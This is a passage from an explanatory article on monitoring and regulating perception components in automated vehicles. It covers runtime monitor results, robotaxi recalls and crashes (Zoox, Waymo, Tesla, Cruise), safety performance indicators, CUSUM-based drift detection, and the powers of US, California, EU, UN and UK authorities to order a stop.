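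| Monitors in use | Wrong and accepted | Wrong and rejected | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Inside the network | 16.2% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 9.7% | 31.1% |

On the 2,212 images, the three monitors together roughly halve the number of errors that get through, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. The result looks much weaker once the rejected images are counted, because the monitors reject 39% of the correct outputs as well as 48% of the wrong ones. Among the outputs they accept, the error rate only falls from 20.2% to 17.7%. The monitors reject 41% of the images overall. Rejecting that many at random would have removed errors on 8.2% of all images, not far short of the 9.7% that the monitors removed.

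The monitor inside the network did best, rejecting 20% of the wrong outputs and 8% of the correct ones. The other two were barely more likely to reject a wrong output than a correct one. This comparison slightly undervalues the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the approved approach even when the network handles them well. The approved conditions also included clear daylight, but the data didn't record the weather, so the monitor couldn't check for it.

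Dario and colleagues next damaged the test images with fog, blur, noise and changes in brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, but the monitor inside the network caught only 6% of the errors, because the noise that caused them also disturbed the numbers that monitor uses. In the heaviest fog, the network was still right on 71% of the images, and the OOD monitor rejected 94% of those. The OOD monitor was much less sensitive to a medium blur like frosted glass. With that blur, the network was wrong on 39% of the images, and the two monitors together caught fewer than a third of the errors.

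The researchers consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because such conditions are rare, but fog is common at some airports. However, they conclude that with the monitors, the system is available too seldom for safety-critical use. They deliberately used a simple OOD monitor. Better ones exist, but few researchers have developed OOD methods for detectors that must locate objects.

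### A robotaxi in the smoke

On 20 June 2026 an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, came upon heavy smoke from a fire. Emergency crews were working behind the smoke and had not yet put out cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it as it reversed out. No one was hurt. This account comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

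Zoox describes the defect as a risk that the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations. The car did eventually stop, but inside the scene it should have avoided, where it could have impeded the fire crews. A company that counted only completed stops might still record this one as a success. A gate with a long enough time budget would have acted before the car reached the smoke.

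Zoox's safety committee decided to issue a recall on 7 July, 17 days after the event. The first version of NHTSA's report, dated 8 July, covers all 105 vehicles with the software. Until a fix was ready, Zoox strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires. These measures presumably rely on outside information about where the fires are, so they help when the car can't recognise smoke reliably, but are less useful in the first minutes of a fire.

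Zoox says the recall repair is complete. It released new software on 15 July to every affected vehicle in use on public roads. The amended filing of 16 July says that this was the only event of its kind. It describes the update as an improvement to an "existing capability", so the car already had some means of recognising smoke. But the filing leaves the cause of the defect blank and includes no test results. Outsiders can't tell whether the car failed to detect the smoke or detected it too late, or how dense smoke must now be before the car reacts.

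Other companies have had similar trouble. *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (The Star, 2026) reports that NHTSA's head wrote to companies about multiple robotaxis that had driven into active emergency scenes. NHTSA hopes to finish broader competency standards for automated vehicles before President Trump's current term ends (Transport Topics, *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*).

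### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so its fallback is the driver. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added a runtime monitor, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.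 As in the low-sun example, the conditions that hid the other car also kept the monitor from warning the driver in time. Without radar, the system had no other kind of sensor to check the cameras against.

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that the crash count is too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes.

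In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. The news site Electrek reports that the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and the trade publication Just Auto reports that the agency is examining six more crashes for a possible link.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks about the timing of each step in the monitor's response to an obscured view: how long the system takes to recognise the problem after it appears, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, how long it takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres during each second of delay.

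Other questions concern the false-alarm trade-off. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. For every update that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, NHTSA also asks how many real detections were lost as a result. Tesla may have had a good reason for a quieter alert, since drivers tend to tune out frequent warnings, but a driver who has stopped watching closely is more likely to miss a yellow symbol than a red one with a sound.

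The letter also cites a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claiming that FSD "can operate in all conditions". If that were literally true, an ODD monitor would have no limit to enforce. Tesla had until 12 August to answer, and there is no public record of a recall or defect finding since then. FSD therefore remains in use in fog and glare, with the driver as the fallback, while NHTSA investigates whether the warning comes early enough for the driver to act.

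## Detecting from field data that an approved component no longer qualifies

A runtime monitor checks one situation at a time. If a detector missed 2% of pedestrians at approval and now misses 5%, no single image reveals the change. Detecting the increase requires records from many vehicles over weeks or months, and a field gate that uses those records to determine whether the detector still qualifies.

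### How an approved component stops qualifying

An unchanged component can stop qualifying when its operating conditions change. The detector that missed 2% of pedestrians by day and 14% at dusk meets a 7% limit only while dusk makes up less than about 42% of its driving. A fleet that works mainly on winter evenings might exceed that share.

Sensors also age. A lens gets scratched or a mounting works loose, and the images get slightly worse each month without failing any check. Objects change too, as when a contractor buys its road workers new clothing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) calls a shift in the inputs "data drift" and a change in how inputs relate to the right answers "concept drift". A city that gives an existing road marking a new meaning causes concept drift, because the image is the same but the old answer is now wrong.

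Changes elsewhere in the software can disqualify an unmodified detector. If another team raised SMIRK's top speed from 70 to 90 km/h, the car would cover 100 metres in four seconds, and the detector's 80-metre range would be too short.

The requirements may also have been incomplete from the start, as the Tempe crash showed. Field data will expose this only if someone records outcomes that the specification doesn't cover.

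Ordinary computer monitoring won't catch these problems, because a model's performance can decline while its processor and memory use stay normal (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*).

### Tying each measurement to a claim

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to keep checking the safety case with safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a metric with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. A 1% miss rate on one camera is not an SPI by itself, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the engineers know which part of the safety case to repair.

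For the pedestrian detector, the indicators might look like this.

| Claim in the safety case | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds pedestrians at dusk | Share missed in labelled dusk encounters | 7% |
| The car seldom drives at dusk | Share of driving time below a set light level | 10% |
| The car rarely injures pedestrians | Injuries across the fleet | 1 per 100 million km |

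The metric in the last row is a lagging indicator, which counts harm after it happens. The other two are leading indicators, which can give a warning before anyone gets hurt. The driving-time metric also needs no labels, because it requires only a light sensor and a clock. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends attaching SPIs to assumptions of this kind, partly because a violation can reveal an edge case nobody had considered.

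An SPI violation doesn't have to stop a car, and one event may not be a violation. If the budget is one injury per 100 million km, a fleet that meets it exactly still has about a 10% chance of an injury in its first 10 million km, but only about a 0.5% chance of two. Data from a single car can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to count injuries across the fleet.

Indicators can also stop working. For example, if the number of labelled dusk encounters falls to nearly zero, the miss count will be low even if the component has not improved. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes "meta-SPIs", which check whether the indicators perform as expected.

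### From a violated indicator to a restriction

In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the dynamic safety case, which connects operating data to the safety case's claims so that the data can show when a claim needs revision. A conventional safety case changes only when someone revises the document. If the dusk indicator in the table passed 7%, the path to an operating restriction would be as follows.

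1. Staff confirm that the misses are real and not labelling errors.
2. They mark the claim that the detector finds pedestrians at dusk as false.
3. They look for every other claim that relies on it. The claim that the car yields to pedestrians after sunset does, but the daytime claim doesn't.
4. The safety case no longer covers the whole ODD, although it still covers daylight.
5. The operator removes dusk from the approved conditions and raises the minimum light level in each car's ODD monitor.

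The search in step 3 is slow in a long document. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022), Cheng, Doan and colleagues tag each part of the safety case and express each piece of evidence as a metric or a logical formula, so that a query can find the evidence that a change has made invalid. Their example is the camera-based emergency braking of a driverless factory vehicle.

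According to *ACCESS* (2024), a method for building dynamic safety cases, the software that evaluates such a case should not take control of the vehicle. That leaves a gap between step 4 and step 5 that somebody has to close. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found that existing tools rarely connect operational signals to the people accountable for acting on them.

Some researchers want the safety case to carry a running measure of confidence. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do this for a detector of traffic cones. They split confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* successes and *s* failures:

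belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty below 0.001. Adding field results to these counts would hide a sudden failure. If the detector missed 50 of the next 100 cones in the field, the combined recall would fall only from 95.7% to 93.9%.

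Herd and Heinemann therefore let confidence grow slowly while the indicator stays within its threshold, and cut it immediately after a violation by moving belief to disbelief. They state that this rule is not Bayesian. The rule makes sense for an alarm, but its result is not the probability that the claim is true, so a gate shouldn't compare it with a limit such as 95%. The method also needs the true number of cones, which a driving simulator supplies in their demonstration but which isn't available on a real road.

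### Nobody labels what the system overlooked

When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, it records the road as empty, so its own record doesn't reveal the miss. According to Naveed and colleagues, engineers often watch for drift in the inputs instead. Drift, like an unfamiliar image, is only indirect evidence of an error. Operators can use four methods to find actual misses, but each fails to detect certain ones.

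In shadow mode, a component runs in the car without affecting the driving, and the developers compare its output with what the driver or the approved version did. This exposes a new detector to real traffic at little risk. However, if the new detector and the approved version both miss the same person, their outputs agree and nobody investigates. The new detector also encounters only situations that arise from driving it doesn't influence. If the car would have approached a crossing faster using the new detector, the recordings don't show what the camera would have seen.

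In offline relabelling, people or slower, more powerful software review recordings afterwards. They can use later frames, so a person who was a blur at 60 metres may be obvious at 20. Most of the effort goes into finding the right clips. If one clip in 50 contains a pedestrian, and 5% of those clips are from dusk, only one in 1,000 shows a pedestrian at dusk. Collecting 42 of them, enough for the smallest possible test of a 7% limit, requires searching about 42,000 random clips.

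Choosing clips by light level saves most of that work and does no harm, because the light sensor doesn't depend on the detector. Choosing clips in which the detector was unsure is riskier. This finds many mistakes useful for training, but it leaves out the people the detector missed with full confidence, so it can't give a miss rate. Also, no one can label a person who is invisible in the recording.

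Sensors can also check each other. Suppose a camera and a lidar pass the same group of pedestrians.

| | Lidar finds the person | Lidar misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Camera finds the person | 850 | 80 |
| Camera misses the person | 50 | Unknown |

The camera missed 50 of the 900 people the lidar found, or 5.6%, which is within a 7% limit. It also found 80 people the lidar missed. If both sensors missed another 40, perhaps because a parked van half hid them, the camera's total is 90 missed out of 1,020, or 8.8%. Comparing the camera with the lidar gives a reliable miss rate only to the extent that the two sensors fail for different reasons.

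Incident reports don't depend on the car's sensors. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted for its school-bus recall, lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November for cars that drove improperly around stopped school buses. No collision occurred, so an indicator that counted only collisions would have stayed at zero. But citations depend on someone being there to notice and report the event, so they will be common around school buses in a city that enforces the rule and rare on an empty road at night, regardless of how often the cars actually fail.

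Of these methods, only random relabelling estimates a failure rate without assuming that something else detected the failures. But it is the slowest to find a rare problem, so an operator needs the other methods to decide where to look.

### Daily checks and false alarms

Suppose staff label 100 randomly chosen encounters a day and raise an alarm on any day with five or more misses. If the detector's true miss rate is still 2%, as it was at approval, the chance of a false alarm is 5% on any one day, and the chance of at least one over 30 days is 79%.

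The bounds for a fixed test are valid for a single look at the data, so they don't hold when the accumulated total is tested every day. A sequential test allows for repeated looks. The statistician E. S. Page published a simple one, the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), in 1954.

The test keeps a running score. Each result changes the score according to how much better it fits a bad miss rate, here 7%, than the approved 2%. A miss adds ln(0.07/0.02) = 1.25, and a detection adds ln(0.93/0.98) = −0.052. A miss therefore counts about 24 times as much as a detection, so in round numbers:

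new score = max(0, old score + 24) after a miss

new score = max(0, old score − 1) after a detection

The alarm sounds when the score reaches 100. A run of results might go like this.

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Miss | 24 |
| 15 people found | 9 |
| Miss | 33 |
| 10 people found | 23 |
| Miss | 47 |
| 5 people found | 42 |
| Miss | 66 |
| 8 people found | 58 |
| Miss | 82 |
| 2 people found | 80 |
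| Miss | 104, alarm |

The score tends to rise when the miss rate is above 4% and fall when it is below. Here, six misses in 46 encounters were enough to flag the component. The same six misses spread over 300 encounters would not have flagged it, because the score would have dropped back to zero between them.

If the detector still misses 2%, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 10,300 encounters, or once in 103 days, while the daily rule gives one every 20 days. If the miss rate jumps to 7%, both detect the change after about 120 encounters on average. Raising the CUSUM's alarm level by 24 points would reduce false alarms by a factor of about 3.5 and delay detection by about 32 encounters.

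The floor at zero stops a good record from hiding a new problem. Suppose the detector has had 200 misses in 10,000 encounters, and then its miss rate rises to 7%. After 120 more encounters, when the CUSUM would typically raise an alarm, the overall miss rate has risen only from 2% to 2.06%.

An alarm shows that the miss rate has probably risen, but does not prove that it is over 7%. A rate of 5% would also trigger the alarm, but later. A sensible first response is to restrict the car in the suspect condition and label more clips from that condition. The calculation assumes that encounters are independent, so ten people missed on one badly lit street could trigger an alarm by themselves. That would be a false alarm about the fleet as a whole, but still worth investigating.

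### What a pooled estimate hid

A test on the whole fleet's results can miss a failure in a rare condition, even if the statistics are sound. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), a method from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, therefore keeps a separate failure estimate for each situation, such as rain at night. It weights these estimates by how often each situation occurs to get an overall figure. If the car estimates an 80% chance that it is in fog, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 of a failure in other situations.

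They trained YOLOv12, a widely used type of object detector, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, and sorted its results on the labelled validation images by weather and time of day. The estimates below include the small correction CUBICS applies for limited data.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
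| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The detector does much worse in fog at dawn or dusk, but only 22 people, fewer than one in 1,000 of the total, were in those conditions. Missing all 22 would have lowered the pooled recall by 0.02 percentage points, so no threshold on pooled recall could have revealed the problem.

Herd and colleagues treat this fog case as one where recall looks adequate but there is too little data, and suggest restricting the detector in fog or testing it further. That reading is generous, because if the 22 results are independent, the upper 95% bound on recall is about 42%, far below the recall on a clear day. Several of the 22 people may have appeared in the same image, which would weaken this evidence. Either way, the detector should be restricted before it is tested further.

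The method depends heavily on sorting results into the right situation. If the software misclassified just 1% of the clear-day results as fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated recall in that fog would wrongly double to 51%. The estimate would also look more certain than it should, because the formula used by Herd and colleagues implies that uncertainty shrinks with every added result, here from 0.083 to 0.030. They report the opposite, that such mistakes increase uncertainty.

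They acknowledge two further limits. The number of situations multiplies with each new condition, so many will contain hardly any data. CUBICS also never discounts old results, so a detector that gets worse can keep a good estimate for a long time. Running a CUSUM alongside CUBICS in each situation would help with the second problem. The experiment used images that people had already labelled, so it doesn't address the lack of labels in live driving.

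### Imaging AI in hospitals

AI errors are easier to detect in hospitals than in car fleets, because a radiologist usually examines every scan that the AI examines. The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, a registry in which hospitals can compare the output of imaging AI with radiologists' reports, and their own results with those of other sites. A drop in agreement between the AI and radiologists at one hospital but not elsewhere would suggest a local cause, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients.

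The radiologist's report is a useful reference, but like the lidar in the earlier example, it can miss some of the same cases as the system it is used to check. Suppose 50 scans show bleeding in the brain and the AI finds 45. If the radiologist finds those 45 and three of the other five, the registry shows that the AI found 45 of 48, or 94%, although the true figure is 90%. The radiologist may also have seen the AI's result before writing the report. Radiologists who trust a "no bleeding" result are more likely to overlook the same bleed, so agreement could rise as they become less careful. Having radiologists read some scans without the AI's result, or checking results against later scans and surgery, would reduce this bias.

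Evidence that such monitoring works is limited. Naveed and colleagues cite a review of AI monitoring in healthcare that found little evidence or practical guidance on how to do it.

### Finding the part that failed

Even a well-documented failure in the field may not show that the perception component is out of specification. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away in San Antonio, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

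The detector would pass a test that checked only whether it reported water. The filing leaves the field for the cause blank. The planning software may have treated slowing down as a sufficient response. The perception component may instead have recognised the water but misjudged its depth, which would make this a perception failure. The requirements might also never have specified what the car should do when it is unsure. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) writes that the software may let the car slow and then drive into standing water, but this summary does not mention that the car had detected anything.

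Engineers can often use the recordings to narrow down which component failed. They replay the event in simulation, replacing the perception output with the true value, in this case the depth of the water. If the simulated car still drives in, the planner is at fault. If it stops, they examine the perception component and how it reports uncertainty. Both may contribute to the failure. In a later recall over freeway construction zones, Waymo blamed wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone.

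On the same day, without waiting for a diagnosis, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles with the system. The filing doesn't mention an SPI, but the response resembles what an SPI with a threshold of zero would trigger, since a single event was enough to show that a claim was false. Acting after one event was reasonable because a flood can kill a passenger, while the restriction prevented only some trips in bad weather.

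Despite the restriction, cars drove on flooded roads again during storms in May, and one in Atlanta stood in water almost up to its headlights, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). A restriction based on forecasts and maps fails when water collects somewhere unexpected, and the car must then rely on the same software that failed in April.

The cars have also made the opposite mistake of stopping unnecessarily. In early May one blocked traffic in Austin at water that human drivers crossed without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November after several cars blocked flooded intersections. An indicator that counted only cars entering floods would have recorded those stops as successes. The right repair depends on the cause. Better water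 detection won't help if the planner drives on after a warning, and a more cautious planner will block more streets if the car can't tell a puddle from a flood.

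## Who has the power to order a stop

Waymo began keeping its cars off flood-prone roads on the same day that one of them drove into a flood. NHTSA opened its investigation into Tesla's FSD in poor visibility in October 2024 and still hasn't announced a defect finding. This difference in speed is partly due to the legal powers of whoever decides. Those who can order a stop differ in what lets them act, who has to prove what, how soon their decisions take effect, and whether they can stop a single function, such as driving at night, or only the whole product.

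| Authority | What lets it act | Who must prove what | Speed | Narrowest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's safety board | Any concern | Nobody outside the company sets the burden | Same day | One road, hour or type of weather |
| NHTSA, for US vehicles | A safety defect | NHTSA, if the manufacturer disputes the defect | Months or years | A repair to one function |
| California's vehicle department | Unreasonable risk, imminent hazard or misleading information | The department makes a finding, then the company must show a fix | At once, or after 30 days | One road type, area or weather condition |
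| EU approval authorities | Serious risk or non-compliance | The manufacturer before approval, the authority afterwards | Without delay if the risk is serious | A correction to one vehicle type |
| UK transport secretary, under a scheme still to start | A failed safety test or a broken requirement | The company before authorisation, the minister afterwards | Depends on urgency | One automated feature |
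| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for medical devices | A reasonable probability of serious harm | The FDA | At once, with a hearing afterwards | One device |

### The operator decides first

An operator's own board has the widest power. It needs no legal grounds, it can act on a single event, and it can keep the cars off one road or stop them for one hour of the day by changing a software limit. It also sees the recordings first. But the company loses money while the cars are stopped, and no outsider can make the board meet.

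Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, kept its fleet running after one of its cars ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and dragged her along the street. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reports that Cruise's leaders cited their overall safety record and called the crash an "extremely rare event". That was poor reasoning, because the fleet had hardly ever had a person trapped under a car and so had no record of handling that situation well.

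### Recalls that leave the cars on the road

No US authority approves a car model before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no federal standard sets a general test for automated driving. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer that later finds a safety-related defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. The filings by Zoox over smoke and by Waymo over floods are such reports.

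NHTSA can also order a recall. It investigates, announces an initial decision, hears the manufacturer's response and then issues a final decision. If the manufacturer still refuses to comply, the government has to prove the defect in court. In a 1975 case about truck wheels made by General Motors, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in normal use can prove a defect. The number that counts as significant depends partly on how important the part is to safety.

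This standard requires proof of failure, so a detector can stay in use when the data are inconclusive. It suits a wheel that cracks on hundreds of trucks, but it is much harder to apply to a perception failure that has happened once, in a situation few cars have encountered.

NHTSA rarely has to order a recall, because manufacturers usually recall vehicles once the agency presses them. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars over FSD's behaviour at junctions, among other things, after NHTSA asked it to, although Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis.

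In a recall, the statute requires the manufacturer to notify owners and provide a remedy, but not to take the cars off the road. Owners may keep driving an unrepaired car, though dealers may not sell a new one with an open recall. If the defect is in the software, the manufacturer can fix it by sending every car an over-the-air update. NHTSA can advise owners to stop using a function in the meantime, but it can't use the recall provisions to set a temporary "daylight only" limit.

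A crash in October 2021 shows the difference between a recall and a suspension. A Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign after its driving software mistook a harmless rounding difference for a navigation fault and shut down. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the company had already corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted this as a sufficient remedy for the three recalled cars, which did not have to leave the road permanently. The state, meanwhile, had suspended the company's permit to operate cars without a human driver.

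NHTSA can open an investigation quickly, but doing so doesn't restrict anything. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the launch in Austin. Its investigation into FSD took 17 months to reach the stage that typically precedes a recall.

### A permit the state can take away

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is in a stronger position because a driverless car needs its permission to operate on the state's public roads. A company needs separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. To charge fares, it also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission.

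Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, days after the utilities commission had let Cruise expand, one of its cars collided with a fire truck on an emergency call. The DMV didn't want to shut the company down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut to the fleet. Like a mileage cap, the cut reduced exposure without making any single car safer, and the crash with the pedestrian came less than two months later.

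### What the Cruise car lost track of

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. An empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman crossing against the signal passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the path of the Nissan, which hit her. She ended up in the Cruise car's lane.

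The car's camera recorded the Nissan hitting her, but the software did not account for the possibility that two other road users might collide. It stopped tracking her two seconds before the car hit her, and then recognised her only intermittently, for the last time 0.3 seconds before impact. The car would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It braked late, for an unidentified object that it treated as a possible pedestrian, and struck her at 18.6 mph.

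The errors after the collision did more to end the company's service. The software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull out of the traffic lane. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again with the woman underneath and dragged her 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping, which the software didn't link to a person either. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving.

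Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). According to Koopman's timeline, which draws on Exponent's report, this can be true only of the period before the Nissan hit her. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the later perception errors were an insufficiency under ISO 21448. The car dragged the woman while pulling over, which was supposed to bring it to a minimal risk condition. Even with the same perception errors, a simple rule that a car must stay where it is after hitting somebody until a person has looked at the video would have prevented the dragging.

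### Twenty-two days to a suspension

Cruise met state officials the next day. The California DMV (2023) says in its suspension order that the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that Cruise did not mention the second movement. Koopman, drawing on the investigation Cruise paid for, writes that staff played the full video but did not mention the dragging, and that officials may have missed it because of a poor internet connection. In both accounts, Cruise knew about the dragging and did not point it out. City emergency staff noticed the dragging and asked questions, but the city had no authority over robotaxis. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two crash reports to NHTSA.

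The California DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two legal grounds for each suspension. The DMV suspended the deployment permit on the grounds that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It suspended the driverless testing permit on the grounds of an act or omission that created an unreasonable risk and a practice that called for immediate suspension. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

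The DMV's order on the testing permit placed the burden of proof on the company. The DMV reasoned that the cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved, and that driverless testing was an unreasonable risk until the DMV could settle the question. NHTSA could not have forced a recall on that possibility alone. The crashed car had been running under the deployment permit, but the DMV applied the same reasoning to the test fleet because it expected those cars to behave the same way.

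Koopman thinks the department arguably suspended the permit more because it felt misled than because of the crash itself. The eleven days between the full video and the order fit that reading, although the department may also have needed the time to study the footage. This matters for gate design because, if he is right, a more candid company with the same software might have kept its permit.

Cruise stopped driverless service in other states, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change the collision software. Many of its leaders, including the chief executive, lost their jobs, and it cut 24% of its staff. Cruise never regained permission to operate in California without a driver, and General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. Repairing the software was not enough to restore the permit, because the DMV wanted evidence about both the software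 and the company.

### Smaller measures since April 2026

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced powers stronger than a warning but short of a suspension. The department can reduce the number of cars, restrict the areas, types of road, hours and weather in which they drive, or require a person in the vehicle. With these powers, it could have required a safety driver in every Cruise car after the collision with the fire truck.

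The California DMV must give 30 days' written notice before acting on most grounds, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard or if the company has misrepresented safety information. It did so in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from freeways but not from surface streets (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). A company under such an order can request a hearing within five days, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime, and a suspended company must show why the suspension should end.

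The rules also let California close the gap in federal recalls. If an automated driving system has an open NHTSA recall, the DMV may immediately suspend the affected vehicles, and only those. Suspension is optional, so a recall alone still doesn't take a car off the road.

Local emergency officials can order a stop fastest. They can send an electronic notice that closes an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out. They don't have to show that the cars are defective. This would help at a fire like the one the Zoox car handled badly, but only after someone had sent the notice.

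Police can now issue notices to driverless cars for traffic violations, but the notices carry no set penalty. Koopman told Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that he doubts fines would have much effect on a large company and thinks the effect depends on what the record leads to.

The rules still have two weaknesses. First, they never define "unreasonable risk", so the department decides case by case where the threshold lies. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points this out and also notes that some of the design requirements may conflict with federal law. Second, the rules don't require an amended permit for a new version of the perception software. A company needs one for seven kinds of change, such as a new area, a new type of road or a top speed more than 15 mph higher, but not for replacing its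 pedestrian detector while keeping the same roads and hours.

### Europe and the United Nations

In the EU, a national authority has to approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it, and the approval holds across the Union. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two main sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that hand control back to a driver, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated ones. Both require evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. They define the term, which California does not, as a risk higher than with a competent and careful human driver.

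The authority's role continues after approval. Manufacturers of fully automated vehicles must report safety-critical events that occur in service. Under the EU's general type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858, a manufacturer whose vehicles present a serious risk must correct them immediately and inform the authority. If it doesn't, national authorities can stop sales and registrations or order a withdrawal or recall. The European Commission can extend these measures to the whole Union.

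The law treats serious risk and non-compliance as separate grounds for ordering a stop. Without the serious-risk ground, an authority could not stop a detector that misses people in a condition its approval never covered.

The UN has no inspectors and can't stop a car. Its regulations work through a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. If a member country finds vehicles that don't match the approved type, it informs the country that approved them, which must get the fault corrected. The first country can ban the sale and use of those vehicles until then. In June 2026 the UN forum adopted two versions of its rules for fully automated driving, because the United States does not belong to the 1958 agreement. The version for countries with self-certification takes effect only through their national law.

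### Britain's licence for a single feature

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines approval with permanent supervision. A company must satisfy the transport secretary that its vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and it then remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. The safety principles used in that test must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The authorisation names each automated feature and where and when it may operate, so the transport secretary can vary or suspend one feature and leave the rest of the car in use.

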